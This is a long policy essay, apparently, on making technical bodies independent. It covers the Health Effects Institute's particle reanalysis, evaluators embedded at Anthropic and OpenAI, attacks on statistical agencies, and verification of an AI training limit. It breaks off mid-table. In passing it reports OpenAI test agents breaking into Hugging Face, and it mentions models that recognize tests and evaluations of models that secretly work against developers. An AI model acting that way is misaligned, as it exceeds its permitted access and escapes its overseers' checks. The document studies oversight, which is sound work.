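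The EPA relied partly on these studies when it set its first limit on fine particles in 1997. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists then demanded the underlying data. They suspected that the researchers hadn't fully adjusted for habits such as smoking. Suppose smoking doubles a person's risk of death, and half the people in a dirty city smoke but only a quarter of those in a clean city do. The dirty city's death rate will be 20 percent higher even if its air does no harm. The Harvard team had adjusted for smoking, but outsiders couldn't tell how well without each person's records.

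Some critics also argued that the public should see any data it had paid for. Others replied that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and that the researchers and their universities had rights in the data. In April 1997, Harvard asked the institute to organize an independent reanalysis. The American Cancer Society later asked the institute to include the second study.

### What the reanalysis checked

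The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute tried to make the result hard for either side to dismiss. The institute appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies but included two scientists who had published doubts about such studies, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal. A separate advisory board included people from Mobil, the United Auto Workers and the EPA.

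Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The panel checked whether applicants had done research to support a position on the particle limit, worked closely with the original authors, or helped write the EPA's assessment of the evidence. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998, everyone involved signed an agreement that let the original researchers keep ownership of the data. Krewski's team could use all of the data in a secure computing facility, but couldn't pass it to anyone else without the owners' written consent, and had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. The team's methods and results would be public.

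Auditors first compared a sample of the data with the original records. They found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included people, but correcting these made no material difference. The team then repeated the original calculations:

| Study | Difference in fine particles between the dirtiest and cleanest cities | Original risk ratio | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic meter | 1.26 | 1.28 |
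| American Cancer Society | 24.5 micrograms per cubic meter | 1.17 | 1.18 |

Getting nearly the same answer from the same data and method mainly shows that the original researchers calculated correctly. Krewski's team also ran a harder test, which was to see whether different methods would change the answer. They added factors the published analyses had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and the link between particles and deaths barely changed.

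Other changes had more effect. When the team allowed for the decline in particle levels during the Six Cities study, the link became much weaker, though still statistically significant. In the larger study, the link weakened when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, which also comes from burning coal and oil, or for similarities between neighboring cities. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths.

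The reanalysis therefore confirmed that people died sooner in dirtier cities but left more doubt about how much of this was due to fine particles. The institute published both findings with comments from the original researchers. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request, too late to inform the 1997 limit but in time for the EPA's next review.

A reanalysis also can't repair poor data. *The EPA's Secret Science*, a critical Fox News column, points out that 70,000 volunteers collected the American Cancer Society's data by questioning friends, relatives and neighbors, and that nobody verified the answers. In the data, people who exercised a lot died at the same rate as people who didn't, which is hard to believe. The criticism is fair, but bad exercise data would create a false link with pollution only if people in dirtier cities also exercised less. Krewski's team couldn't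 rule this out with the same questionnaires, so the best check was to repeat the study with different people.

### The campaign for public data

Demands for the data continued after the reanalysis. In 2013, the House science committee subpoenaed the data from the EPA, and between 2014 and 2017 the House passed three bills to stop the agency from relying on studies whose data weren't public. None became law. In 2018, Scott Pruitt's EPA proposed a similar rule.

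Andrew Wheeler issued a softer version in January 2021. It required the EPA to give more weight to studies whose data on doses and their effects were available for independent checking, and let the administrator make exceptions. A federal judge in Montana soon found that the agency had wrongly treated the rule as an internal procedure so that it could take effect immediately. He annulled it on 1 February at the Biden administration's request, without deciding whether requiring open data was a good idea.

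President Trump's May 2025 order on "Gold Standard Science" requires agencies across the government to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, subject to laws and policies that protect personal and confidential business information. This duty covers data an agency possesses, so it doesn't force a university to hand over its files. But the order also directs agencies to use transparent, reproducible science, which gives officials grounds to discount a study whose data are private. A senior political appointee in each agency handles alleged violations, and so may judge whether scientists followed the order.

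There is a good argument for public data. Limits on air pollution cost companies billions of dollars, and people who dislike a finding will look hardest for mistakes in it. The institute gave only one team access to the data, and it chose that team itself, so a critic who wanted to try a different method had to persuade that team to use it.

But removing names wouldn't make the Six Cities records anonymous. One of the cities was Portage, Wisconsin, a small town where someone who knew a participant's age and date of death could probably find the obituary. Deleting those details would protect the participants but ruin a study of when people die. A strict rule would also exclude older studies whose participants had been promised confidentiality, however good the research was. Long-term studies of this kind are often the best evidence that pollution causes harm, so the rule would tend to weaken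 pollution limits even if the people who wrote it didn't intend that.

Controlled access is the better rule for health records. An agency could require researchers to open the data behind a major rule to qualified outsiders, including critics, under an agreement like the 1998 one. The agency should let more than one team apply. This would be slower and more expensive than posting a file online, so it makes sense only for the few studies that determine a costly rule.

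### Whether the funders got research they could believe

The institute published a result that many in industry had hoped to overturn, and manufacturers kept funding it. This is good evidence that industry money needn't determine the findings. The test could have been harder, though, because limits on fine particles also fall heavily on coal plants and steelmakers, which weren't the institute's main funders. The reanalysis also didn't satisfy the most determined opponents. Tony Cox objected that such studies show only correlation, which no audit of the records could resolve.

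In a critical 1993 review, the National Academy of Sciences recommended that the institute find sponsors outside the car industry and worry less about balancing its funding exactly. In response, the institute broadened its work and began reanalyzing other people's data. But its annual budget stayed at about $6 million for its first two decades, even as American consumer prices roughly doubled, because the founding agreement had no provision for raising it.

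The EPA later gave the Health Effects Institute more money. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. The institute has also extended its model to the energy industry. The institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) still describes joint funding by government and industry, and claims a "prominent and critical role" in informing American air quality standards. The institute is describing itself, but the Six Cities project supports the claim.

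Equal funding also means that either side can withdraw about half the core budget. In July 2025, the EPA announced that it would eliminate its Office of Research and Development, one of the EPA offices listed on the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page. Other EPA offices could take over the payments. If none did, the institute would have to shrink or lose much of its credibility by depending mainly on industry.

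### Evaluators inside AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, but spent only six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they admitted that the agents had much worse judgment than people.

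On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing the redacted material. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for such work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

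Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria, listed in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, include financial independence from the company. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but its partners would still prefer to keep Anthropic's business.

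OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview, and Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

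The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms. Its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support most of those criticisms.

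| Safeguard | Health Effects Institute | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders with opposing interests | Yes | No, but METR takes no payment | No |
| Assessors chosen independently of the company | Yes, by a board both funders accept | No | No |
| Separate committee to review the work | Yes | No | No |
| Freedom to publish all findings | Yes | Mostly, with narrow redactions | Partly |

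Confidentiality is also harder to manage in AI. The confidential parts of the Six Cities data were people's identities, which could be kept secret when the risk ratios were published. In an AI company, the evidence itself may be secret. If a training method caused a model to deceive people, for example, evaluators can't fully explain the danger without describing the method, which the company may regard as a trade secret. A separate review committee would help, because its members could read the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether the redactions changed its meaning.

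The institute's ban on policy recommendations would be a poor rule for these evaluators. The institute can report only its findings because the EPA has the power to act on them. No American regulator has comparable power over a dangerous AI model, so an evaluator who sees the company breaking its own safety rules should be free to say so and recommend a remedy.

### The auditor in the White House Accord

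On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire or work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its November agreements as support for these commitments.

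The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. If a company decides to review one in every thousand of its agents' tasks, an auditor can confirm that it does so, even if a sensible person would review far more.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, so it lacks the institute's joint funding and jointly approved board. Each company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which could order improvements but has an interest in avoiding bad publicity. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and could use those meetings to commit to publishing the auditors' reports and having other experts review them.

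The six companies could also pay into a common fund. To match the US testing center's $10 million a year, each would need to contribute less than $1.7 million a year. A board acceptable to both the government and the companies could then assign evaluators, so an evaluator that published something unwelcome wouldn't need the same company to hire it again. The companies can easily afford this, but they would have to give up choosing their evaluators.

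## Protecting the body from the government it serves

A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop hiring the evaluator. A government can also dismiss the head of a technical body, cut off its funding or put its chief statistician on trial. Since 1995, governments have done each of these to bodies whose technical work was sound.

### Why Congress closed its own technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because it no longer wanted to rely on the president's experts to explain technologies such as supersonic aircraft and missile defense. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, approved each study and chose the director, who served a six-year term.

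OTA's reports described several options for Congress and the likely effects of each without recommending one, so members of either party could cite them. For example, OTA's 1988 study of Soviet nuclear tests left Congress to decide how much accuracy a treaty needed.

Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of that spending. In June 1995, after a campaign led by a Republican, Amo Houghton, the House voted to keep a reduced version of OTA, but the Senate disagreed and the office closed that September. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still legally exists but has no money, whereas the CTBTO has a budget but no legal existence.

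People have attributed the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to its slowness, though Congress had funded it for two decades despite this. Its studies often took a year or two, so the membership of Congress might change between the request and the report. Some Republicans also remembered OTA's skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program, though these were already several years old.

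Budget politics explains the timing better, but not why Congress eliminated OTA in particular. Congress cut its auditors at GAO by about a quarter but kept them, and it also kept the Congressional Research Service, though both agencies were supposed to be neutral too. The most important difference was probably who used them. The research service answers questions from any member, while OTA worked mainly for committees, whose Democratic chairs had just lost their posts. Many of the new Republicans had never needed OTA, and its neutrality gave them little reason to attack or defend it.

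### Argentina's price index

In early 2007, Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. She had refused to tell the trade secretary, Guillermo Moreno, which shops her staff visited to collect prices. The law kept those names confidential, and an official who knew them could have pressured the shops to hold down the prices used in the index.

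Supermarket prices that the economist Alberto Cavallo collected online rose about 20 percent a year between 2007 and 2011, while the official inflation rate was around 8 percent. The low official rate saved the government money because it had sold bonds whose value rose with the official index. Over four years, a bond worth 100 pesos would rise to 136 at 8 percent inflation and 207 at 20 percent, so the holder lost about a third of what the government had promised.

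Officials fined economists who published their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then announced an average of those estimates each month. In 2013, the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, the first time it had censured a member. None of this repaired the index, which a new government suspended at the end of 2015 and replaced the following June. Bevacqua returned to the institute but lost her job again within about two months, after disagreeing with its new head about how quickly the institute could produce reliable figures.

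Outsiders could expose the false index because anyone can check the price of milk. They couldn't force the government to publish a true one.

### The Greek deficit

Greece's government said in 2009 its deficit for the year would be 3.7 percent of national income. By April 2010, the official figure was 13.6 percent, and in May the country accepted an international bailout that required harsh spending cuts. Andreas Georgiou, who had spent 21 years at the IMF, took over the new Greek statistical authority that August. In November, he revised the 2009 deficit to 15.4 percent.

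Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, had often refused to vouch for Greek figures, but it accepted without reservations those produced under Andreas Georgiou, the head of Greece's statistics office. Prosecutors nevertheless charged him in 2013 with exaggerating the deficit to justify austerity. The bailout came three months before he took the job, so his deficit figure can't have caused it, though it may have made later cuts easier to defend.

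Greek courts eventually cleared him of falsifying the deficit. But in 2017, a court convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the figure to Eurostat without letting his authority's board vote on it. The European code for statisticians makes the head of an office solely responsible for such decisions. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial because its top court had ignored his request to consult the EU's own court.

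Georgiou served his full five-year term, and Eurostat's support protected his numbers, but he was still taken to court. Other statisticians will have noticed how he was treated for doing accurate work.

### The American jobs report

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, lowering the June figure from 147,000 to 14,000.

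Such revisions are routine. The bureau surveys a sample of employers and publishes a first estimate before all of them have replied. It then adds the late replies and recalculates its adjustment for seasonal patterns, such as schools closing for summer. That day, Stephen Miran, President Trump's chief economist, told reporters that quirks of the seasonal adjustment explained about 60 percent of the revision. He also told Axios, in *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025), that the bureau needed "fresh eyes".

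Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. He claimed that she had rigged the numbers against him and had inflated them in 2024 to help Kamala Harris. A White House statement, quoted in NewsBusters' *BLS Employment Report Errors Have Been Four Times Larger than Usual*, instead accused her of a "history of inaccuracies and incompetence".

The evidence is against the first charge. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) explains that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. Trump's main example was an overstatement of 818,000 jobs in the year to March 2024. The bureau announced the correction in August 2024, before the election, when it could only embarrass the Democrats. Trump's later nominee for commissioner, Brett Matsumoto,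 told senators he didn't believe anyone had fabricated the data, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

The second charge has some merit, since employers and investors act on first estimates, and these had been far off. But McEntarfer was probably not the cause. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026) notes that the bureau's funding has fallen by well over 20 percent since 2010, after inflation, while employers and households have become harder to reach. The margin of error at 90 percent confidence is now about 122,000 jobs, so in about half of this year's reports the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The revisions also continued after McEntarfer's dismissal. The largest since then came out on 7 August 2026, hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto.

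McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term, but the law allows a commissioner to be "sooner removed". Other protections worked better. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* reports that the White House withdrew its first nominee, E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, after several Republican senators refused to meet him. Matsumoto, whom the Senate later approved, had worked at the bureau since 2015. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, found no evidence of manipulation under the acting head who served in the interim, and the bureau continued to report job losses in some months.

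The bureau's slower loss of staff and data may matter more, because a president who wants less bad news doesn't have to falsify a number that the bureau can no longer afford to produce. Mutikani reports that more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It had also collected fewer consumer prices and stopped calculating about 350 producer price indexes.

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the rise in economic uncertainty after the dismissal to estimate that preserving trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of the agency's budget. The estimate is very rough, because Trump had announced new tariffs the night before and the jobs report was itself alarming, so it is hard to know how much of the uncertainty came from the firing. Erica Groshen is also a former head of the bureau.

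The attacks continued after another agency raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent in November 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Renews War on Federal Data With Rant on ‘Fake Economic Numbers’* reports that Trump demanded an investigation because the better figure had appeared after the midterm elections. A statistical agency can't avoid such complaints by revising its figures in the government's favor.

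### Closing an office

Dismissing one person attracts attention, but an agency head can also eliminate an entire office. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin eliminated the agency's Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff at the start of 2025. He did it as an internal reorganization, without asking Congress for a new law.

The office had produced the assessments behind national air quality limits, including the limit on fine particles. It also assessed the dangers of chemicals such as formaldehyde, and chemical companies had long criticized that work. Zeldin created a smaller science office under his own supervision and moved some researchers into the offices that write rules for air, water and chemicals.

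The EPA argued that this reorganization would tie research more closely to the agency's legal duties. It may well make some of the work more relevant, since scientists who sit near rule-writers can answer their questions quickly. But a toxicologist who thinks a solvent is more dangerous than expected may now have to tell a manager who has already promised a lenient rule, whereas in the old office she had a different boss. A legal limit on dismissing that boss would have achieved little, because the administrator could abolish the whole office.

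### What the Supreme Court changed

Congress has often tried to protect officials by letting the president remove them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law didn't allow removal for that reason, and she sued.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 against Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner whom the president had removed. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. It considered the FTC's work executive because the agency makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had protected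 FTC commissioners from removal without cause.

The ruling directly concerns one agency, but dozens of others have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove their members at will. It also notes that the ruling leaves open what happens to lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants.

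The Federal Reserve was an exception. Trump had dismissed Lisa Cook, one of its governors, claiming cause. The court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues, according to Texas Standard. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration hadn't let her argue her case. The justices accepted the Federal Reserve's protections because of its unusual history, which a new technical body would not share.

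The head of an institute that only tests AI models and publishes the results might still keep protection against dismissal, because the majority declined to define executive power fully. It also contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress do its work. If the institute could also fine a developer for refusing a test, a court would be more likely to see its work as executive. This gives Americans a new reason to consider the arrangement that British MPs proposed, in which one body tests and another enforces.

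The court also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. A new version of OTA, which was one such agency, would be fairly safe from the president, but Congress could close it as easily as it closed the original.

### The case against insulation

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the *Slaughter* opinion, argued that voters can control officials only if the president can. The people then "know whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly. He also thought that insulated agencies don't escape politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. He could quote Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, who had made much the same point as a professor in 2001.

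This is a serious argument for bodies that make rules, because it is hard to defend a system in which voters choose a new government but can't change policy on mergers or pollution. However, The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) cites Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority but warned that the president can now use the enormous powers Congress had given these agencies. Congress might never have granted those powers if it had expected the president to control them.

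The argument is much weaker for bodies that measure. Voters need to know how many people are out of work before they can decide whom to blame. If a president can replace the person responsible for the count whenever he dislikes the result, voters will find it harder to hold him to account.

Statisticians make some choices that politicians could reasonably want to influence, such as which surveys to run. They can also do bad work for years. An elected government should set the budget and the broad questions, and should be able to remove an agency head whose work is poor. But it should first have to show that the work is poor through an outside review of the methods, covering more than one unwelcome result. The Greek board that wanted to vote on the deficit figure could have asked for such a review, since a vote couldn't change how much the government had borrowed.

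### Six protections compared

| Protection | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Georgiou served all five years in Greece | McEntarfer lost her job in the second of four |
| Removal only for cause | Cook has stayed at the Federal Reserve so far | Slaughter lost her seat on the FTC |
| Multi-year or fee funding | The Federal Reserve pays its own costs, so presidents who want lower interest rates can't cut its budget | The US consumer finance bureau's acting head refused its funding in 2025 |
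| Treaty basis | The head of the nuclear inspectorate won a third term in 2005 | The head of the chemical weapons inspectorate lost his job in 2002 |
| Several paying governments | Others paid more when the United States stopped funding the IPCC in 2017 | The World Health Organization cut its planned budget by about a fifth after the United States decided to leave |
| Users who would miss the product | The US jobs report | Canada's compulsory long census form in 2010 |

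Independent funding protects a body only if the person who requests the money wants the body to survive. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress, but its director must request it. In February 2025, Trump's acting director requested nothing for the next quarter.

At the two inspectorates, the treaty's protection depended heavily on other governments. José Bustani, who ran the chemical weapons body, was trying to bring Iraq into its treaty when the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. Member states voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstaining. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he didn't get the job back. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the nuclear body, reported in March 2003 that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. The United States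 opposed giving him another term but dropped its opposition after finding too little support.

Having several funders helps most when no single contribution is very large. The IPCC's costs are small enough that other countries can cover a missing share, but the World Health Organization relied on the United States for far more money than its other members were willing to replace.

Users of official statistics can't stop a determined government by protesting. Hundreds of Canadian organizations objected when the government made the long census form voluntary, and the chief statistician resigned, but the form became compulsory again only after a change of government. In the United States, more than 100 groups protested in September 2026 about delays to a major Census Bureau survey. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the next release still has no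 date.

But users of an agency's statistics make interference politically riskier. The American Statistical Association found at least 86 news outlets that covered McEntarfer's dismissal in the first four days. It found 11 articles and some public radio coverage of the administration's removal, six months earlier, of Peggy Carr, who had a six-year term as head of the education statistics agency. Investors read the jobs report within seconds of its release, but few read school test results. The association thinks the coverage of McEntarfer's dismissal contributed to the failure of Antoni's nomination, which seems likely, though his own record also hurt him.

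The US government's AI testing center, which has been renamed twice, has none of the first five protections. It has also weakened the sixth by releasing fewer reports, because people won't notice the loss of results they never see. It could start to change this without a new law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its jobs reports well in advance, so people notice when one is late. The center could likewise publish at least a summary of its evaluations on a fixed date and state what it had withheld for security reasons.

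## Testing how far the precedents carry over to AI

A fixed publication date suits the American jobs report because the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures much the same thing every month. An AI testing center may have to replace its tests between one report and the next. How much it can copy from older bodies depends on how closely AI resembles the things those bodies measure. The argument from precedent has four premises:

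1. AI activity leaves traces that outsiders can measure.
2. Those traces bear on what rule-makers care about.
3. A technical body can hire neutral experts.
4. Its methods stay valid long enough to justify building an institution around them.

Nuclear test monitoring met all four conditions well enough to work. AI meets some of them much better than others, so negotiators can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a rule that relies on the ones it meets better.

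### What a training run leaves behind

Suppose several countries agree to ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a run at that limit needs about 970 gigawatt-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need some 320,000 chips and a steady 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

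That is hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways a government can look for such activity without the other country's permission: searching satellite images for large buildings and their heat, monitoring electricity use, following chips through customs records, tracing payments, and encouraging insiders to talk.

Each method has a weakness. A country could bury the data center or put it inside a power plant, pump the heat into a lake, buy chips through shell companies or make its own. Wasil and colleagues expect a combination of methods to work better, because one may catch what another misses. This is true if the methods fail independently. But a government that built one underground site on a military base, with its own generators and domestically made chips, might defeat four of the five methods at once, leaving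 only insiders to reveal it.

The bigger difference from a nuclear test is that a trained model is just a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies it doesn't need a training run and can run the copy on far fewer chips than training took. Every nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs its own uranium or plutonium. Inspectors who verify training can therefore learn who built a large model but not who has it now.

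### From electricity to danger

A data center's power meter doesn't show what the chips are doing. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a Uppsala University blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contrasts a cluster of chips that can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because chemical weapons inspectors also check factories that make ordinary industrial chemicals, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also tracks uranium meant for power stations. Both can handle dual use because the danger is tied to something they can measure. For example, uranium enriched to 90 percent is suitable for a bomb whoever owns it.

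The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of operations in a training run, which is a much worse guide to danger. A very large weather model might exceed the limit and be harmless, while a smaller model trained mainly on software flaws might be better at breaking into hospital computer systems. A regulator could test for the dangerous ability directly, but would then have to deal with models that recognize tests.

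### Who would do the inspecting

The Pentagon could pay universities to improve seismology, and other countries had their own seismologists. But most of the people who know how to train the largest AI models work for a few American and Chinese companies.

Senior AI engineers are also expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at the leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty engineers at the bottom of that range would cost $25 million a year, which governments could afford, since it is less than a fifth of the CTBTO's budget. At the top of the range, they would cost $150 million, more than the CTBTO's entire budget.

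Neutrality may be harder to secure than funding. An engineer who joins an AI inspectorate from a developer may still own shares in that company or hope to return to it. The chemical weapons organization limits its inspectors to seven years, which has led to a loss of expertise, according to the Uppsala paper. In an AI inspectorate, the same rule could send people back to the companies they had inspected.

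But much of the work doesn't require these engineers. Electrical engineers and auditors can count chips, read meters and check seals. A body that verifies the number of operations would need only a few specialists to interpret logs of chip activity, far fewer than a body that judges whether models are dangerous.

### How long a method lasts

The Uppsala paper notes that the 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still largely work because the weapons have barely changed. It estimates that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Governments negotiated the nuclear test ban unusually quickly, but the negotiations still took more than two years, and the ban isn't in force after thirty.

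A limit on training operations can also become obsolete, even if inspectors count the operations perfectly. Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the number falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations now will take about 10²⁶ in two years. Developers could then build the model the negotiators feared without exceeding the limit.

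Some methods will last much longer than others. SWE-bench Verified was useful for less than two years, but a power meter will probably still work in 2040. Negotiators could therefore put the inspectors' rights in the treaty and let a technical committee revise the number. The European air pollution treaty of 1979 did something similar by leaving emission cuts to later protocols. However, governments will argue about every revision, since each one helps some developers and hurts others.

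### What 33 treaties can and can't tell us

The Uppsala post came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked with a database at the university's Alva Myrdal Centre. The data cover 99 compliance mechanisms, such as inspections, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The post examines who did the inspecting. Treaty members may inspect each other, create a new organization to do it, or borrow inspectors from an existing one.

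In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used institutional inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties among many countries, the parties used institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

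One paper concludes that an AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. The inspectorate would rely mainly on a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit when something looked odd, and also make routine visits to the largest sites. An unexplained surge in computing would trigger some inspections automatically, because the paper finds that countries tend not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector.

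These ideas are reasonable, but the numbers support them less than they seem to. There are only 99 mechanisms in total, so 4.9 percent of the bilateral ones is at most four, and the tenfold difference depends on a handful of cases. Mechanisms within the same treaty also tend to resemble each other. The data cover what treaties provided for, not whether anyone was caught cheating. Institutions may use more remote monitoring simply because two of the largest, the IAEA and the CTBTO, monitor things that cameras and sensors can detect.

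The study also assumes a treaty among many countries and sets aside whether one is possible. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and if only those two made an agreement, they would probably inspect each other, by the study's own figures. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for 13 years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither government had to find neutral experts, because each trusted its own.

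### Where the proposals disagree

Baker examined how well verification worked, which the Uppsala study leaves out, by comparing treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet weapons, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's older inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite them. Governments then gave the agency much greater powers.

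This is encouraging, but a successful violation might never become known, so the true record could be worse. The strong systems also had few attempted violations to detect.

Baker estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less, if inspectors had the chip mechanisms he wants researchers to develop and the rules covered only large-scale development in data centers. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) relies less on new technology. Even under pessimistic assumptions, it finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some of those agreements with existing hardware. Checking AI development in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

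In one of its schemes, governments would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centers and build a separate data center that all sides had inspected and trusted. Computers there could analyze secret information without revealing it. For example, they might repeat a sample of the calculations that a company had recorded and report only whether the results matched.

Wasil and colleagues are more cautious, warning that nobody has yet determined how well some of the hardware methods work in practice. They also think that inspectors visiting a data center probably won't be able to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one unless the chips log their own activity.

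The main disagreement is about what to fund first. The Uppsala paper favors starting with remote monitoring, while Baker and the Oxford report favor starting with hardware and inspection methods. Remote monitoring is cheaper and could begin sooner, but it mostly finds large buildings that use a lot of power, and most of their owners would readily admit to having a data center. The difficult part is finding out what goes on inside. Hardware research therefore seems the better investment, with monitoring used mainly to find undeclared sites.

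Baker and the Uppsala paper also differ on who should raise the alarm. Baker describes how the IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to look for secret sites. The Uppsala paper calls for automatic triggers, so that verification doesn't depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. A sensible treaty would allow both, because an intelligence agency may know about a site that uses too little power to set off an automatic trigger.

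### A body to verify a limit on training

Here is how such a body might look if the United States and China agreed to the limit of 10²⁷ operations and let other countries join. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Choice | Precedent | How it could fail |
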